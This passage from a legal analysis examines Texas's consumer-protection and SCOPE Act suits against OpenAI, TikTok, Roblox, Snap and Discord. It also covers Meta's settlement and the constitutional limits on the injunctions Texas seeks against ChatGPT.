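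The two accounts of the age checks can partly be reconciled. Predicting an age means estimating it, while verifying it usually means checking proof such as a document, so OpenAI could have an age prediction tool and still verify nobody's age. Texas's claim that the free version has no gatekeeping "whatsoever" is harder to reconcile with a system that moves users of uncertain age into a restricted version. Florida had used almost the same phrase about the free version in June, so Texas may have copied it without considering the age prediction tool. How accurate the tool is, and how much the restricted version limits users, are questions for discovery.

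The Act does not generally require age verification. Under section 509.051, a provider must have people register an age before they create an account, but it still complies if someone gives a false age. The allegation about the paid version therefore describes no obvious violation, because Texas says that OpenAI asks for an age. The allegation about the free version is stronger if people can open a free account without giving an age. If they can use ChatGPT without an account, the requirement does not apply to that use.

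The claim about parents has the clearest basis in the law's text. Section 509.101 requires a provider to verify a parent's identity and relationship to the child. OpenAI's June statement mentions tools for parents but not any check that the adult using them is a parent. If the company doesn't check, an older friend could presumably pose as one. Texas made the same type of claim against TikTok. The state could prove this one by showing how an adult sets up the controls, without having to argue about how ChatGPT behaves.

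Florida also complained that OpenAI does not require a child's account to be linked to a parent's. That alone would not violate the Texas law, because the SCOPE Act gives parents a right to supervise their children's use but does not require supervision. The parental tools must do everything listed in section 509.054, so a tool that let parents see how their child used ChatGPT but not limit the time spent on it would not comply.

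Texas says that parents lack tools to limit the sharing or sale of a child's information. The Act already forbids a provider to share or sell a known minor's information without a verified parent's permission, so a parent who wants no sharing should not need to do anything. Sharing such information without that permission would be a more serious violation than failing to provide the tool. If OpenAI does not share it, a jury may see the missing tool as a technicality, although Texas could still seek a penalty.

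Subscriptions are not part of the reported allegations, but they might involve a violation that is easier to prove. Section 509.052 forbids a provider from letting a known minor make purchases through the service without a verified parent's permission. Suppose a 16-year-old registers with her real age and then pays for ChatGPT. If the Act applies and OpenAI has not verified a parent who allowed the purchase, the sale is a violation. OpenAI's records would show both her age and the payment, which would also make such violations unusually easy to count.

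OpenAI's age prediction could also give it more duties under the Act, which defines a known minor as someone the provider knows to be under 18. It is unclear whether a confident prediction counts as knowledge. OpenAI can argue that the Act lists the ways a provider comes to know a child's age, such as registration or a report from a parent, and that a statistical guess is not among them. Texas can answer that the list is not expressly exhaustive. If Texas is right, a child who registered as 21 could become a known minor once the software identified her as a child, and OpenAI would then owe her all the duties it could have avoided by relying on the age she gave.

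## Suing over false promises of safety

Texas can sue over children's safety online without relying on the SCOPE Act. If a company has told parents that its product is safe and the product falls short of that promise, the attorney general's office can sue for deception under the DTPA. The office has sued TikTok, Roblox, Snapchat and Discord on this basis since January 2025. It won an important ruling in September 2026, when a judge found that TikTok had misled people about two of its protections for children.

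### How the method works

The promises may appear in app store descriptions, content rules or advice to parents. Investigators may test them by opening an account as a 13-year-old and recording what they see, or the attorney general's office may obtain internal documents that show which rules the company's moderators really follow.

Suppose a company tells parents that its app's teen mode blocks videos about drugs, but a 15-year-old using that mode sees one and later overdoses. If the family sues over the overdose, they have to connect it to the video, and the company can answer that the child had other problems or saw similar things elsewhere. Texas can instead sue over the promise, and a test account that receives drug videos in teen mode would be good evidence that the promise was false. The overdose would make the case more persuasive, but Texas would not have to prove what caused it.

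In a filing against Discord, Texas's lawyers wrote that the state "need not prove harm, irreparable injury, or the inadequacy of damages" to win an injunction, according to MLex's *Texas argues for lower injunction standard against Discord on safety settings* (2026). They argued that the DTPA's requirement that a suit be in the public interest takes the place of the harm a private plaintiff would have to show.

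Other states have succeeded with the same theory. In March 2026, after one day of deliberation, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the risks its platforms pose to children and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Meta said it would appeal.

Suing over false promises of safety works best when the promises are specific. Texas can test whether a filter removes nudity, but a company's claim that it cares deeply about safety is closer to an opinion. Courts generally assume that no reasonable customer relies on vague self-praise, which lawyers call puffery.

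This approach also has the awkward consequence that a company can comply by promising less. If an app stopped saying it was suitable for 12-year-olds, its statements might become true even though its 12-year-old users still saw the same videos. The DTPA bans withholding information, but that makes silence only somewhat risky.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects online services from liability for their users' posts, but a company's promise about safety is its own statement. The company can also correct that promise without removing posts, whereas complying with the SCOPE Act's filtering rule would have meant removing them.

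Texas seems to have written its DTPA petition against TikTok with this in mind. The state asks the court to stop TikTok from making false statements about its content, age ratings and addictiveness, and to make the company disclose what it really allows. None of the specific orders the state requests would require TikTok to take down a video.

Texas points to users' videos to prove TikTok's promises false, so the company can still argue that the state is really punishing it for its decisions about which videos to leave up. That argument is not very convincing when the state wants only a more accurate statement, but it becomes more convincing when the state also wants to change what people see, as Texas does in the Discord case.

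Some states have tried another way around Section 230, suing over addictive design. A Minnesota judge let such a case against TikTok proceed because it concerned "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm", not particular content, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). The judge also rejected TikTok's First Amendment defence. A California judge took the same view of Section 230 in a tentative ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

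In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, unanimously rejected Meta and TikTok's argument that Section 230 made them immune from a large group of addiction lawsuits, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). None of these decisions binds a Texas court, but they suggest that Section 230 has become a less reliable defence, even against claims that depend more directly on harm than a deception claim does.

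Free speech is an even weaker defence, at least against a legal claim about advertising. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state can ban a false safety claim without passing the strict test that the SCOPE Act's filtering rule failed. A platform could argue that its content rules are a statement of editorial policy, not an advertisement. TikTok would have some trouble making that argument because its app store pages link to its terms of service, which link to the rules.

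### What Texas accused TikTok of saying

Texas filed its second suit against TikTok on 9 January 2025, relying only on the DTPA. The first seven of the petition's ten counts concern the ratings and content descriptions that people see before they download the app.

Apple asks developers to describe the profanity, sexual content, drug use and mature material in their apps as "none", "infrequent/mild" or "frequent/intense". According to the petition, TikTok chose "infrequent/mild" for all four, which led Apple to offer a rating of 12+. TikTok could have chosen 17+ instead. It also claimed a "T for Teen" rating in the Google and Microsoft stores.

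The state checked these descriptions with a test account. It found, among many other things, an interview with a man who said he used methamphetamine to motivate himself and a recipe that hides the taste of a 95% alcohol spirit. The petition says TikTok shows such material to 13-year-olds who have not searched for it.

These examples prove that the videos exist, but "infrequent" is a claim about how often they appear. If 1% of the videos TikTok shows contained drugs, sex or heavy swearing, someone who watches 300 videos a day would see three of them. TikTok could fairly call that infrequent, though a parent could fairly disagree. Texas similarly argues in the petition that even a small percentage means the average user sees mature content every day. Many passages about TikTok's internal measurements are blacked out in the public version of the petition, so outsiders cannot tell the real percentage.

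The tenth count is about TikTok's Community Guidelines, its published rules on what people may post. TikTok told users that it would remove any content that broke these rules. The rules said, among other things, "We do not allow the depiction, promotion, or trade of drugs". Texas alleges that the promise was untrue for two reasons:

- Moderators worked from separate internal rules, which TikTok calls Playbook Rules. These allowed some material that the public rules appeared to forbid, including an undisclosed exception for cannabis in the United States.
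- Some material broke even the internal rules but got past the filters and moderators. TikTok calls this "leakage". Its public reports gave the number of videos it had removed but not the number it had missed.

A written instruction to leave up content that the public rules forbid is more damaging than leakage because it is much harder to explain. Every large platform misses some posts, and a company can say that no sensible parent expects perfection.

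In two other counts, Texas says TikTok should have disclosed how much adult content it carried and should have warned people that the app is addictive and harms some users' mental health. Both counts rely on subdivision 24 of the DTPA, which sets a stricter test of knowledge and intent.

In the petition, the state also anticipates the objection that a free app is not a service under the DTPA. It argues that users agree by contract to let TikTok earn money from their use of the app, and that TikTok sells them virtual gifts and other products. To show that the statements mattered to families, the state quotes a TikTok representative who testified in an Indiana case that parents could reasonably rely on what the company says about its content.

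### The ruling against TikTok

In July 2026 Texas asked for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without trial because the facts that matter are not in real dispute. The motion was much narrower than the petition. *Texas seeks summary judgment that TikTok content moderation was deceptive* (Swift, 2026) reported that the motion concerned the Community Guidelines and Restricted Mode, a setting parents can use to filter out mature material. Texas argued that TikTok's internal guidance contradicted its public rules, and that Restricted Mode failed to filter sexual and violent content effectively.

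None of the ten original counts is specifically about Restricted Mode. Texas may have added the claim later or relied on the petition's general complaint about TikTok's safety statements. The office presented the judge with two promises that it could check against fairly concrete evidence, and did not pursue the argument over what "infrequent" means.

Judge Cory Liu of Travis County granted the motion on 10 September 2026. He found that TikTok had violated the DTPA in two ways, according to Reuters' *Texas judge rules TikTok misled users on child safety feature* (2026):

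- TikTok told users that it would remove content that violated its Community Guidelines. Internally, it classified some of that content as "hard to find" instead of "do not allow", and the content stayed on the platform.
- Restricted Mode did not work as TikTok advertised. It exposed minors to content that the company had said it would filter out.

The first finding depends mostly on TikTok's own words. Texas could compare the company's public rules with its internal labels, which would have left little for a jury to judge. TikTok might argue that making a video hard to find is sensible protection, and it may be right, but it had told users it would remove the video.

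For the second finding, the state showed that children could still reach graphic material with Restricted Mode switched on (Stan, 2026, *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents*). Nearly any filter lets something through, so the result presumably depended on how strongly TikTok had described this one. A company that says its filter "may not catch everything" would be in a better position than one that presents it as a way to keep such material away from children.

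Accounts of the ruling differ on intent. Stan writes that Liu found TikTok had misled the public intentionally. The Reuters report does not mention intent, and the passage of the ruling quoted in MLex's *TikTok violated state consumer protection law, Texas judge says* (2026) refers only to "misleading consumers". Intent could affect the size of the penalty, although Texas did not need to prove it to win.

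Liu's decision also implies that he did not accept the free-app argument, at least as a complete defence. A higher court could disagree. TikTok did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment made outside business hours.

The ruling left penalties and other remedies for a trial. Paxton's office expected the court to schedule it in October, but no report of a trial, verdict or settlement has surfaced. The claims about age ratings and addictiveness were apparently not part of the July motion, and it is unclear whether Texas will still pursue them.

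A penalty trial would matter beyond TikTok because the court would have to decide how to count violations when a company makes statements to millions of people. Texas alleges in its petition that TikTok misled parents and minors "at least hundreds of thousands of times". At the maximum of $10,000 per violation, 200,000 violations would allow a penalty of $2 billion, but the penalty would be very small if the court counted each false statement once, however many people saw it.

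TikTok may prefer to settle before a judge or jury chooses between those methods. In August it settled three addiction suits brought by young people, and Stan notes that it has never reached a jury in such a case. Meta settled a child-safety case in Texas for over $1 billion about two weeks before Liu ruled. But TikTok would be negotiating after a court had found it liable, and Stan describes Texas as the first state to establish the company's liability.

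### Roblox and the failed nuisance claim

Texas sued Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, in November 2025. In its petition, the state accuses the company of advertising itself as safe while knowing that adults used the platform to find and abuse children, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Texas AG Declares Game Over For Roblox In Child Safety Lawsuit* (2025). The state also alleges that Roblox exaggerated how well its safety tools worked and allowed unmonitored communication with minors.

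The state used these facts to argue both that Roblox had made false statements to parents and that the platform was a common nuisance because it facilitated grooming and trafficking. A nuisance claim does not depend on what the defendant said, because it is about a harmful condition that the defendant creates or allows.

On 6 March 2026 Judge Sherine Thomas let Texas's claim about false statements by Roblox proceed and dismissed the nuisance claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Roblox Must Face False Statement Claim in Texas Trafficking Suit* (2026). At a hearing, Texas had said that Roblox lies when it tells parents that a robust team of moderators immediately removes harmful material after a complaint. Thomas's ruling lets Texas try to prove this, without deciding whether it is true.

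Her reasons for separating the two claims are unclear. One possible explanation is that the nuisance claim depended on what predators did and wrote on the platform, which would leave it more exposed to Section 230. The claim may also have failed for a reason specific to Texas nuisance law.

Texas picked a promise it can test, because Roblox should have records of when complaints arrived and when its moderators acted. If they usually took several days, the company would struggle to defend the word "immediately." Roblox could still dispute what it told parents, since Texas's lawyer paraphrased the promise at the hearing.

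A nuisance claim succeeded in New Mexico, where a judge found in August 2026 that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay more than half a billion dollars, on top of the jury's award. Tech Policy Press' *Courts find platforms addictive and dangerous by design* describes this as apparently the first such finding against a platform. The money will pay for therapists, screening and treatment for teenagers. A DTPA penalty goes to the state and does not have to help anyone the product has hurt, so Texas lost a potentially useful remedy when Thomas dismissed its nuisance claim.

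It is unclear what has happened in the Roblox case since March.

### Snapchat

Texas sued Snap in February 2026, accusing it of addicting children to Snapchat and deceiving parents about the app's dangers. Snap said it strongly disagreed with the complaint, which it said "fundamentally distorts how our platform works", according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. Snap also said no single measure can remove every risk online.

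That reply would help Snap more in a suit over harm. Nobody can reasonably blame Snap for failing to remove every risk, but Texas can win under the DTPA if Snap told parents that a risk was smaller than it was. The reply does help Snap if its public statements acknowledged that some risk remained, because parents who read them would have less reason to feel deceived. There is no known ruling on the deception claim.

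### Discord, from investigation to petition

Texas sued Discord in Collin County under the DTPA and the SCOPE Act, as it did Snap and OpenAI. In the Discord case, the attorney general's office turned a broad concern about a platform into a claim about particular statements.

In October 2025, after the killing of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk, Paxton widened his investigation of Discord to cover sexual exploitation and extremist content. He said Discord had "a legal obligation to prevent minors from being exposed to these evils".

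Section 230 and the court order against the SCOPE Act's filtering rule would make such an obligation difficult to enforce. When Texas sued on 22 May 2026, it relied mainly on Discord's public statements.

The petition quotes Discord's claims that safety is "at the core of everything we do" and "built into every aspect of our product and policies", as The National Law Review's *Texas AG Secures Temporary Restraining Order Against Discord* (2026) describes. Discord also promised zero tolerance for anyone who endangers or sexualises children. Against these statements Texas set several facts about the product, as it alleges them:

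- The default settings were loose. They allowed direct messages, left friend requests open to a wide audience and used weaker filters for sensitive content.
- Discord relied on the birthdate that each user typed in and did not check it.
- Much of the moderation fell to volunteers, whom Discord did not train and who had no way to get a quick response from the company.

Discord has about 650 million registered accounts, according to PPC Land's *Texas sues Discord for deceiving parents and exposing children to predators*, so a small weakness in the default settings could affect many people. Texas asked for civil penalties, the revenue Discord had earned from unlawful conduct, and an order to set all safety settings to maximum by default. It also asked for mandatory age verification under the SCOPE Act, but that request looks weak because the Act does not generally require it.

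Discord said the lawsuit "does not reflect the platform we have built", according to The Texas Tribune. The company said that roughly 80% of its users are adults, that users must be at least 13, and that it has robust safety features for teenagers.

### Testing "safe by default"

Texas Policy Research's *Texas Secures Discord Injunction as Child Safety Debate Grows* describes two days of hearings in Collin County at which both sides presented evidence. State investigators testified that they had opened an account as a 13-year-old and found many communication features switched on. Texas compared this with Discord's public descriptions of the platform as "Safe by Design" and "Safe by Default".

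Pamela Wisniewski, an expert witness for Discord, said that safety by design is more a design philosophy than a fixed engineering standard. A company that follows it considers safety throughout development and weighs the risks and benefits of each feature. This is a good answer to the first slogan, because a company could follow the philosophy and still choose settings that Texas objects to.

It is a weaker answer to the second slogan, because a default is a specific setting that anyone can check by opening a new account. Discord could still argue about whether the setting was safe. Its witnesses said that strict defaults can cut teenagers off from communities and mentors, make it harder to report misconduct privately, and push some users towards second accounts or less regulated platforms.

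Texas also pointed out that Discord already used stricter defaults in the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil. Discord therefore had the technical ability to protect Texan children better, but this is evidence of deception only if its statements led Texans to believe that they already had the stricter defaults.

Texas Policy Research, which is generally wary of regulating lawful online speech, considers deception claims an appropriate use of existing law if the state can prove them. It is more cautious about ordering companies to redesign their products, which is where the Discord case has gone furthest.

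### Orders to change the product

On the day Texas sued Discord, a Collin County court issued an emergency temporary restraining order without hearing from the company. The court found good cause to believe that Discord had misrepresented its platform as designed to keep users safe. It lifted the order about two weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Restraining Order Against Discord in Safety Case Lifted for Now* (2026).

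On 24 July Paxton announced an injunction that will apply while the case continues. Discord had agreed to the terms without admitting that it had broken the law, though Paxton called the injunction a victory. State AG Report's *AG Paxton Secures Court Order on Discord Child Protection Measures* lists several of the terms.

| | Emergency order, May 2026 | Agreed injunction, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
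| Sensitive content | Block it by default on Texas accounts | Block it for teenagers, and lock the setting unless Discord confirms that the user is an adult |
| Messages from strangers | Switch off direct-message permissions by default | Send them to a separate request inbox |
| Checking ages | No reported term | Extend the checks used in the United Kingdom to Texas within 90 days |
| Safety slogans | Stop using "safe by design", "safe by default" and "zero tolerance" where practice differs | No reported term |
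| Reporting | Give the court data on settings, staffing and bans within 14 days | Report progress to the state every 30 days |

Texas accused Discord of making false statements, but the reported terms of the July agreement cover how the product works. A company can end a deception by correcting the statement or changing the product to match it. Changing the product does more for children, and it probably suits Discord too, because it can keep calling itself safe with better justification.

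A court would face harder questions if it imposed such terms without agreement. An order to block sensitive content for teenagers resembles the SCOPE Act's filtering rule. Discord could argue that Texas was using a law about deception to obtain a rule the state could not enforce directly. Texas could reply that it was only holding Discord to its own promises. Because Discord consented, no judge had to choose between these arguments. The agreement lets the company raise its legal defences later, including its objections to the court's jurisdiction and the choice of county.

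The 90 days ended around 22 October 2026, although Discord could ask for more time if it was making a good-faith effort. It is unclear whether Discord met the deadline. Texas is preparing to seek civil penalties at trial, where it will have to prove that Discord's statements were deceptive.

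## What settlements required and what Texas asks the court to order

On 26 August 2026, a month after Discord agreed to change its product, Meta agreed to change Facebook and Instagram and to pay Texas more than $1 billion. The settlement is by far the largest known result of Paxton's child-safety cases, but its terms are mild compared with what he wants from OpenAI. Texas is asking a judge to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from releasing new models to Texans until an outside evaluator approves them.

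### Meta's child-safety settlement

The settlement resolved allegations that Meta deliberately made its platforms addictive to minors, let children under 13 use them, and failed to protect young people from harmful content and predators, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas over $1 billion*. Meta denied the allegations. Published accounts name no statute, so it is unclear whether Texas gave up claims under the DTPA, the SCOPE Act or both. The suit Texas filed in May over the privacy of WhatsApp messages presumably continues, because the settled allegations do not cover that issue.

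Meta accepted ten years of rules for teenagers' accounts on Facebook and Instagram:

- Meta must use stricter methods to establish users' ages.
- Teenagers have a default limit of two hours a day, which covers both platforms combined.
- Notifications are off by default during school hours, although a parent can change this, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas AG Paxton Announces $1 Billion-Plus Meta Settlement*.
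- A night-time mode restricts notifications and other features.
- Likes and reactions are hidden by default, to discourage teenagers from comparing themselves with others.
- Meta must continue to limit unsuitable content and offer tools for parents.

It is unclear whether a teenager can lift the two-hour limit without a parent. The money will fund youth mental health services, crisis resources, after-school programmes and grants to schools, whereas Meta's 2024 payment over facial recognition went to the state's general revenue.

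On the same day, Meta settled with 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced. Texas had not joined the federal lawsuit that led to that agreement, Klibanoff reported, and its own deal is separate. The two deals have much in common, but more details are available about the multistate one. It blocks teenagers from midnight to 6 a.m. and turns off their notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Only a parent can lift the overnight block, and an independent auditor will oversee compliance, according to the California Attorney General's Office. The agreement also bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, Fortune (2026) reported. None of these details has been confirmed for Texas, and the multistate agreement needed a court's approval.

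According to PBS, Meta put the total cost at up to $18 billion, paid annually over ten years. That figure apparently includes Texas. About 70% is guaranteed. Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make matching payments. If they do, Meta will also tighten its limits to one hour a day on each app and block use from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

No payment schedule for Texas has surfaced, so whether any of its money depends on these rivals is unknown. If the same split applied to Texas, $300 million of every $1 billion would be conditional. California, which has about a quarter more people than Texas, expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion from the multistate agreement. Texas therefore seems to have gained little by negotiating alone this time, unlike in its location-tracking case against Google.

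Critics disagree about what is wrong with the settlement. Rania Mankarious, who runs Crime Stoppers of Houston, told Fox 26 Houston that a two-hour limit helps with compulsive use but does little about what children see and whom they talk to, because a child can come across almost anything within five minutes. Texas Policy Research's *Meta Settlement Raises Texas Parental Rights Questions* argues that the deal goes too far and that lawmakers, who answer to voters, should decide whether teenagers need a two-hour limit. It also warns that Meta can afford to follow rules that might ruin a smaller competitor.

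Mankarious's point applies even more to a chatbot. A limit on hours would do nothing about one dangerous answer in the first minute.

### The orders sought against OpenAI

The 67-page petition names six companies linked to OpenAI, as well as Altman, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Texas wants both a temporary and a permanent injunction. The reported demands are that the court should:

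- forbid the defendants to offer ChatGPT to minors in Texas
- require adequate age verification
- forbid the release of any new AI model to Texas users until an independent evaluator, whom the court has approved, reviews its safeguards and approves the release
- stop ChatGPT from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and how to commit violence, as Smalley describes
- restrict features that may encourage compulsive use
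- impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 per DTPA violation
- order disgorgement, meaning that the defendants would surrender what they gained from unlawful conduct
- make the defendants pay the state's legal fees

Klibanoff mentions "other restrictions" as well, so the list may be longer.

| | Meta's settlement with Texas | Orders sought against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Stricter methods of establishing age | Adequate age verification |
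| Access for minors | Two hours a day by default, with night-time restrictions | None |
| Product design | Notifications off in school hours, likes hidden | Limits on compulsive features and on dangerous advice |
| Outside review | None reported, though the multistate deal has an auditor | An evaluator must approve each new model before release |
| Money | More than $1 billion | Penalties, disgorgement and legal fees |

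Texas has already obtained measures from both Meta and Discord similar to the age checks and design changes it now seeks. It had also already sought disgorgement of revenue from Discord's allegedly unlawful conduct, although there is no sign that Discord has surrendered any.

Texas is not known to have obtained the other two main demands from anyone. Meta and Discord can still serve teenagers under the new rules. Character.AI came closest to a ban when it stopped minors from having open-ended conversations, but it did so voluntarily. As for outside review, Pieces Technologies could choose to hire an auditor to support its accuracy figures, and the multistate auditor will assess features that Meta has already introduced. Unlike the evaluator Texas seeks in the OpenAI case, neither auditor can stop a product from reaching the public.

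### What the consumer law lets a judge order

Section 17.47 of the DTPA lets a court issue injunctions to stop and prevent violations of the Act. If a jury found that OpenAI falsely advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, the obvious order would be to stop advertising it that way. OpenAI would argue that the judge should not also forbid it to serve teenagers, since serving them is not deceptive in itself.

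Texas can reasonably reply that a company barred only from repeating its exact words could mislead people again in slightly different ones. For this reason, federal courts have long allowed the Federal Trade Commission to prohibit conduct related to a deception as well as the deception itself. The Texas Legislature told courts to consult federal decisions when deciding what counts as deceptive, but it gave no such instruction about remedies, so these rulings help Texas only by analogy. They also require a reasonable connection between the violation and the order. A false statement about teenagers' safety is obviously connected to teenagers' access, but it has very little connection to an adult's use of a model OpenAI has not yet built.

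The SCOPE Act gives the judge firmer grounds for some orders. If it covers ChatGPT, the court can require OpenAI to register users' ages, verify parents and provide the tools the Act describes. But the Act is written for services that minors use, and it lets their parents relax several of its limits. If the court banned minors from ChatGPT, parents would have no accounts to supervise. Texas may therefore want the ban and the parental tools as alternatives.

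A New Mexico judge recently ordered Meta to redesign its product over the company's objections. The judge, who compared Meta to a polluting factory, required time limits and changes to push notifications for young users, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). He had found a public nuisance, which leads naturally to an order to remove the harm. Texas has no nuisance count against OpenAI, and a Texas judge dismissed the nuisance claim it brought against Roblox.

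Texas may also have difficulty obtaining disgorgement. Section 17.47 allows orders that compensate identifiable people or restore money acquired through an unlawful practice. If 100,000 Texans had each paid $240 for a year of ChatGPT because of a false claim, the court could order refunds of $24 million. Disgorgement is instead based on what the defendant gained, and the money may go to the state. In its petition, Texas blames deceit for the rise in OpenAI's value from about $17 billion to more than $1.4 trillion. Even if a judge reads the section to allow disgorgement, Texas would have to separate what OpenAI gained by deceiving Texans, likely a very small part of that $1.4 trillion, from what it gained honestly or outside Texas.

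### Barring minors

People under 18 have free-speech rights, including a right to receive information. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that a state's power to protect children does not include a general power to decide which ideas may reach them. A complete ban on minors using ChatGPT would stop the dangerous conversations, but it would also stop a 17-year-old from using it to revise chemistry, practise Spanish or ask about an election.

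If a court applied strict scrutiny, Texas would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. OpenAI could point to parental controls, its restricted version for teenagers, and the Meta and Discord settlements, in which Texas accepted less restrictive terms.

If a court bans one company's product, teenagers can also still use another company's chatbot. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, made this argument about social media when he called on rivals to adopt Meta's new rules, saying that teenagers "move fluidly across dozens of apps". Texas can reply that a court can only deal with the company being sued, and that the existence of other sellers doesn't make one seller's deception less serious.

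Texas's best argument is that it is asking for a remedy after a trial, not defending a general law about children and speech. The state could say that if OpenAI convinced parents it had protections that did not exist, it should not have young customers until those protections work. Texas can also dispute that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is, in a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death. That ruling was preliminary and does not bind a Texas court, and teenagers' right to receive information does not obviously depend on whether a person wrote it.

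The Legislature considered a similar ban in 2025 but did not pass it. As first written, House Bill 186 would have kept everyone under 18 off social media. It passed the Texas House 116 to 25, but the Senate never voted on it, according to Texas Policy Research. The group opposed the bill because it overrode parents who thought their child was mature enough to use social media, and the demand against OpenAI would override parents in the same way. A failed bill does not limit a judge's powers, but OpenAI can fairly say that Texas is asking one judge to order a policy that legislators did not adopt.

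A temporary ban would be easier to defend, particularly if it ended once OpenAI had passed specified safety tests and let parents give verified consent.

### Age checks and the 2025 Supreme Court decision

A ban on minors would also affect every adult user in Texas, because OpenAI would have to find out who is an adult. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a 2023 Texas law that places a similar burden on adults. The law requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors.

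Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep such material from minors, and that this power includes requiring proof of age. Adults have a right to see the material, but the majority held that having to prove their age burdens that right only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' speech based on its content.

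The decision helps Texas because OpenAI can no longer argue that demanding proof of age online is unconstitutional in itself. But the majority's reasoning depends on the type of material, and minors have a right to read most of what ChatGPT writes, though they have no right to see pornography. An order to check ages before sexual conversations would fit the decision well, but an order to check them before any conversation would go far beyond it, and a court might well apply strict scrutiny.

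Privacy is also a bigger concern with a chatbot. Someone who shows a driving licence to use ChatGPT may then ask about an illness or a divorce, and would have to trust OpenAI to keep the licence record separate from the conversations. Texas could reduce this concern by accepting an outside service that confirms only that a user is over 18. It could also accept OpenAI's age prediction for most users and require proof only in doubtful cases. The SCOPE Act does not generally require age verification, so Texas would have to justify an order requiring it mainly as a remedy for deception.

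### Limits on dangerous answers

An order to stop giving tips on suicide or violence would be hard to write, even though hardly anyone would defend the tips. It would have to distinguish a method of self-harm from advice on helping a suicidal friend, and a diet that encourages anorexia from an ordinary one. It would also have to be clear enough for OpenAI to know in advance what would break it. A federal court has already found the SCOPE Act's filtering duty, which covers a similar area, too vague.

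Language models also make mistakes at some rate, however well they are trained. Suppose a million conversations touch on suicide and ChatGPT handles 99.9% of them properly. The remaining 1,000 would each breach an order that allowed no failures. The DTPA's $50,000 cap on penalties for such breaches might be trivial to OpenAI, but a judge can also punish disobedience as contempt of court, which would matter to Altman, who is also a defendant.

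Texas law limits court orders against future speech. In *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court held that a judge may order the removal of statements already found defamatory but may not prohibit similar statements in the future. Texas could argue that its case is different because *Kinney* concerned a person's statements about someone else, not a commercial product that gives instructions for self-harm. The Constitution also does not protect some instructions for violence, such as those that are part of helping someone commit a crime.

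The state would do better to ask for a process than for perfect answers from ChatGPT. A judge could require OpenAI to test the chatbot regularly on an agreed set of dangerous requests, report the failure rate and correct any advertising that the results contradict. That would link the order to the deception Texas has to prove, and both sides could tell whether OpenAI had complied.

### Approval before release

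The demand for an outside evaluator resembles a licensing system for one company. The Legislature normally creates the state's licensing systems, sets their standards and provides for appeals. When it passed TRAIGA in 2025, it did not require anyone to approve a general-purpose model before release. OpenAI can argue that a judge should not add such a requirement under the DTPA.

The OpenAI demand also raises a constitutional objection if a model's output counts as speech, because courts are most suspicious of restrictions that apply before anyone has spoken. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to justify any ban, decide quickly and allow prompt review by a court. The reported wording of the OpenAI demand includes no deadline, safety standard or appeal. It would let the evaluator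 withhold a model from every adult in Texas, including one who wanted to use it only for writing software.

Because companies update their models often, the state would also have to say whether a small update creates a "new" model under this wording. If every update needed approval, Texans might have to wait for fixes to the safeguards that Texas considers too weak. The court would have to find an evaluator with enough expertise and no financial ties to OpenAI or its competitors.

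Texas can point out that judges appoint outside monitors for companies that have broken the law, and that doing so does not amount to licensing the industry. The evaluator would review safeguards, not opinions, and would need the judge's approval to be appointed. This is a reasonable defence of a monitor but a less convincing one of a veto, because a monitor normally reports to the judge, who then decides what to do. Texas could fix many of the demand's problems by giving the evaluator 30 days, limiting the review to the safety claims in OpenAI's advertising, and leaving any decision to block a release to the court. Even then, Texas would first have to win at trial or persuade the judge that the danger was too urgent to wait for one.

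### Room to bargain

A settlement can include terms that a judge would refuse to impose, because the company consents. Meta accepted a two-hour limit on Instagram, so no court had to decide whether the DTPA authorises one. The demands against OpenAI may therefore be useful to Texas even if it could never win them in court.

The Discord case supports this reading, because Texas first asked for maximum safety settings by default and accepted narrower changes two months later. A similar compromise with OpenAI might replace the ban on minors with age checks and verified parental consent, and replace the evaluator's veto with an auditor who reports after release. This is a guess, as no talks between Texas and OpenAI have been reported.

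OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry, so it might ask for stricter terms that take effect only if competitors also accept them, as Meta obtained in the multistate agreement. Texas could find that attractive because it would answer the objection that teenagers will simply switch chatbots. Texas Policy Research warns that a large company can use such arrangements to press costly rules on its rivals.

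An extreme demand gives Texas leverage only if OpenAI thinks a judge might grant it. OpenAI's lawyers will probably worry more about penalties and the internal documents Texas could obtain before trial than about the evaluator. Paxton's term ends in January 2027, so unless the case settles within weeks, his successor will decide which of these demands to keep.

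## Which parts of the OpenAI petition come from earlier cases

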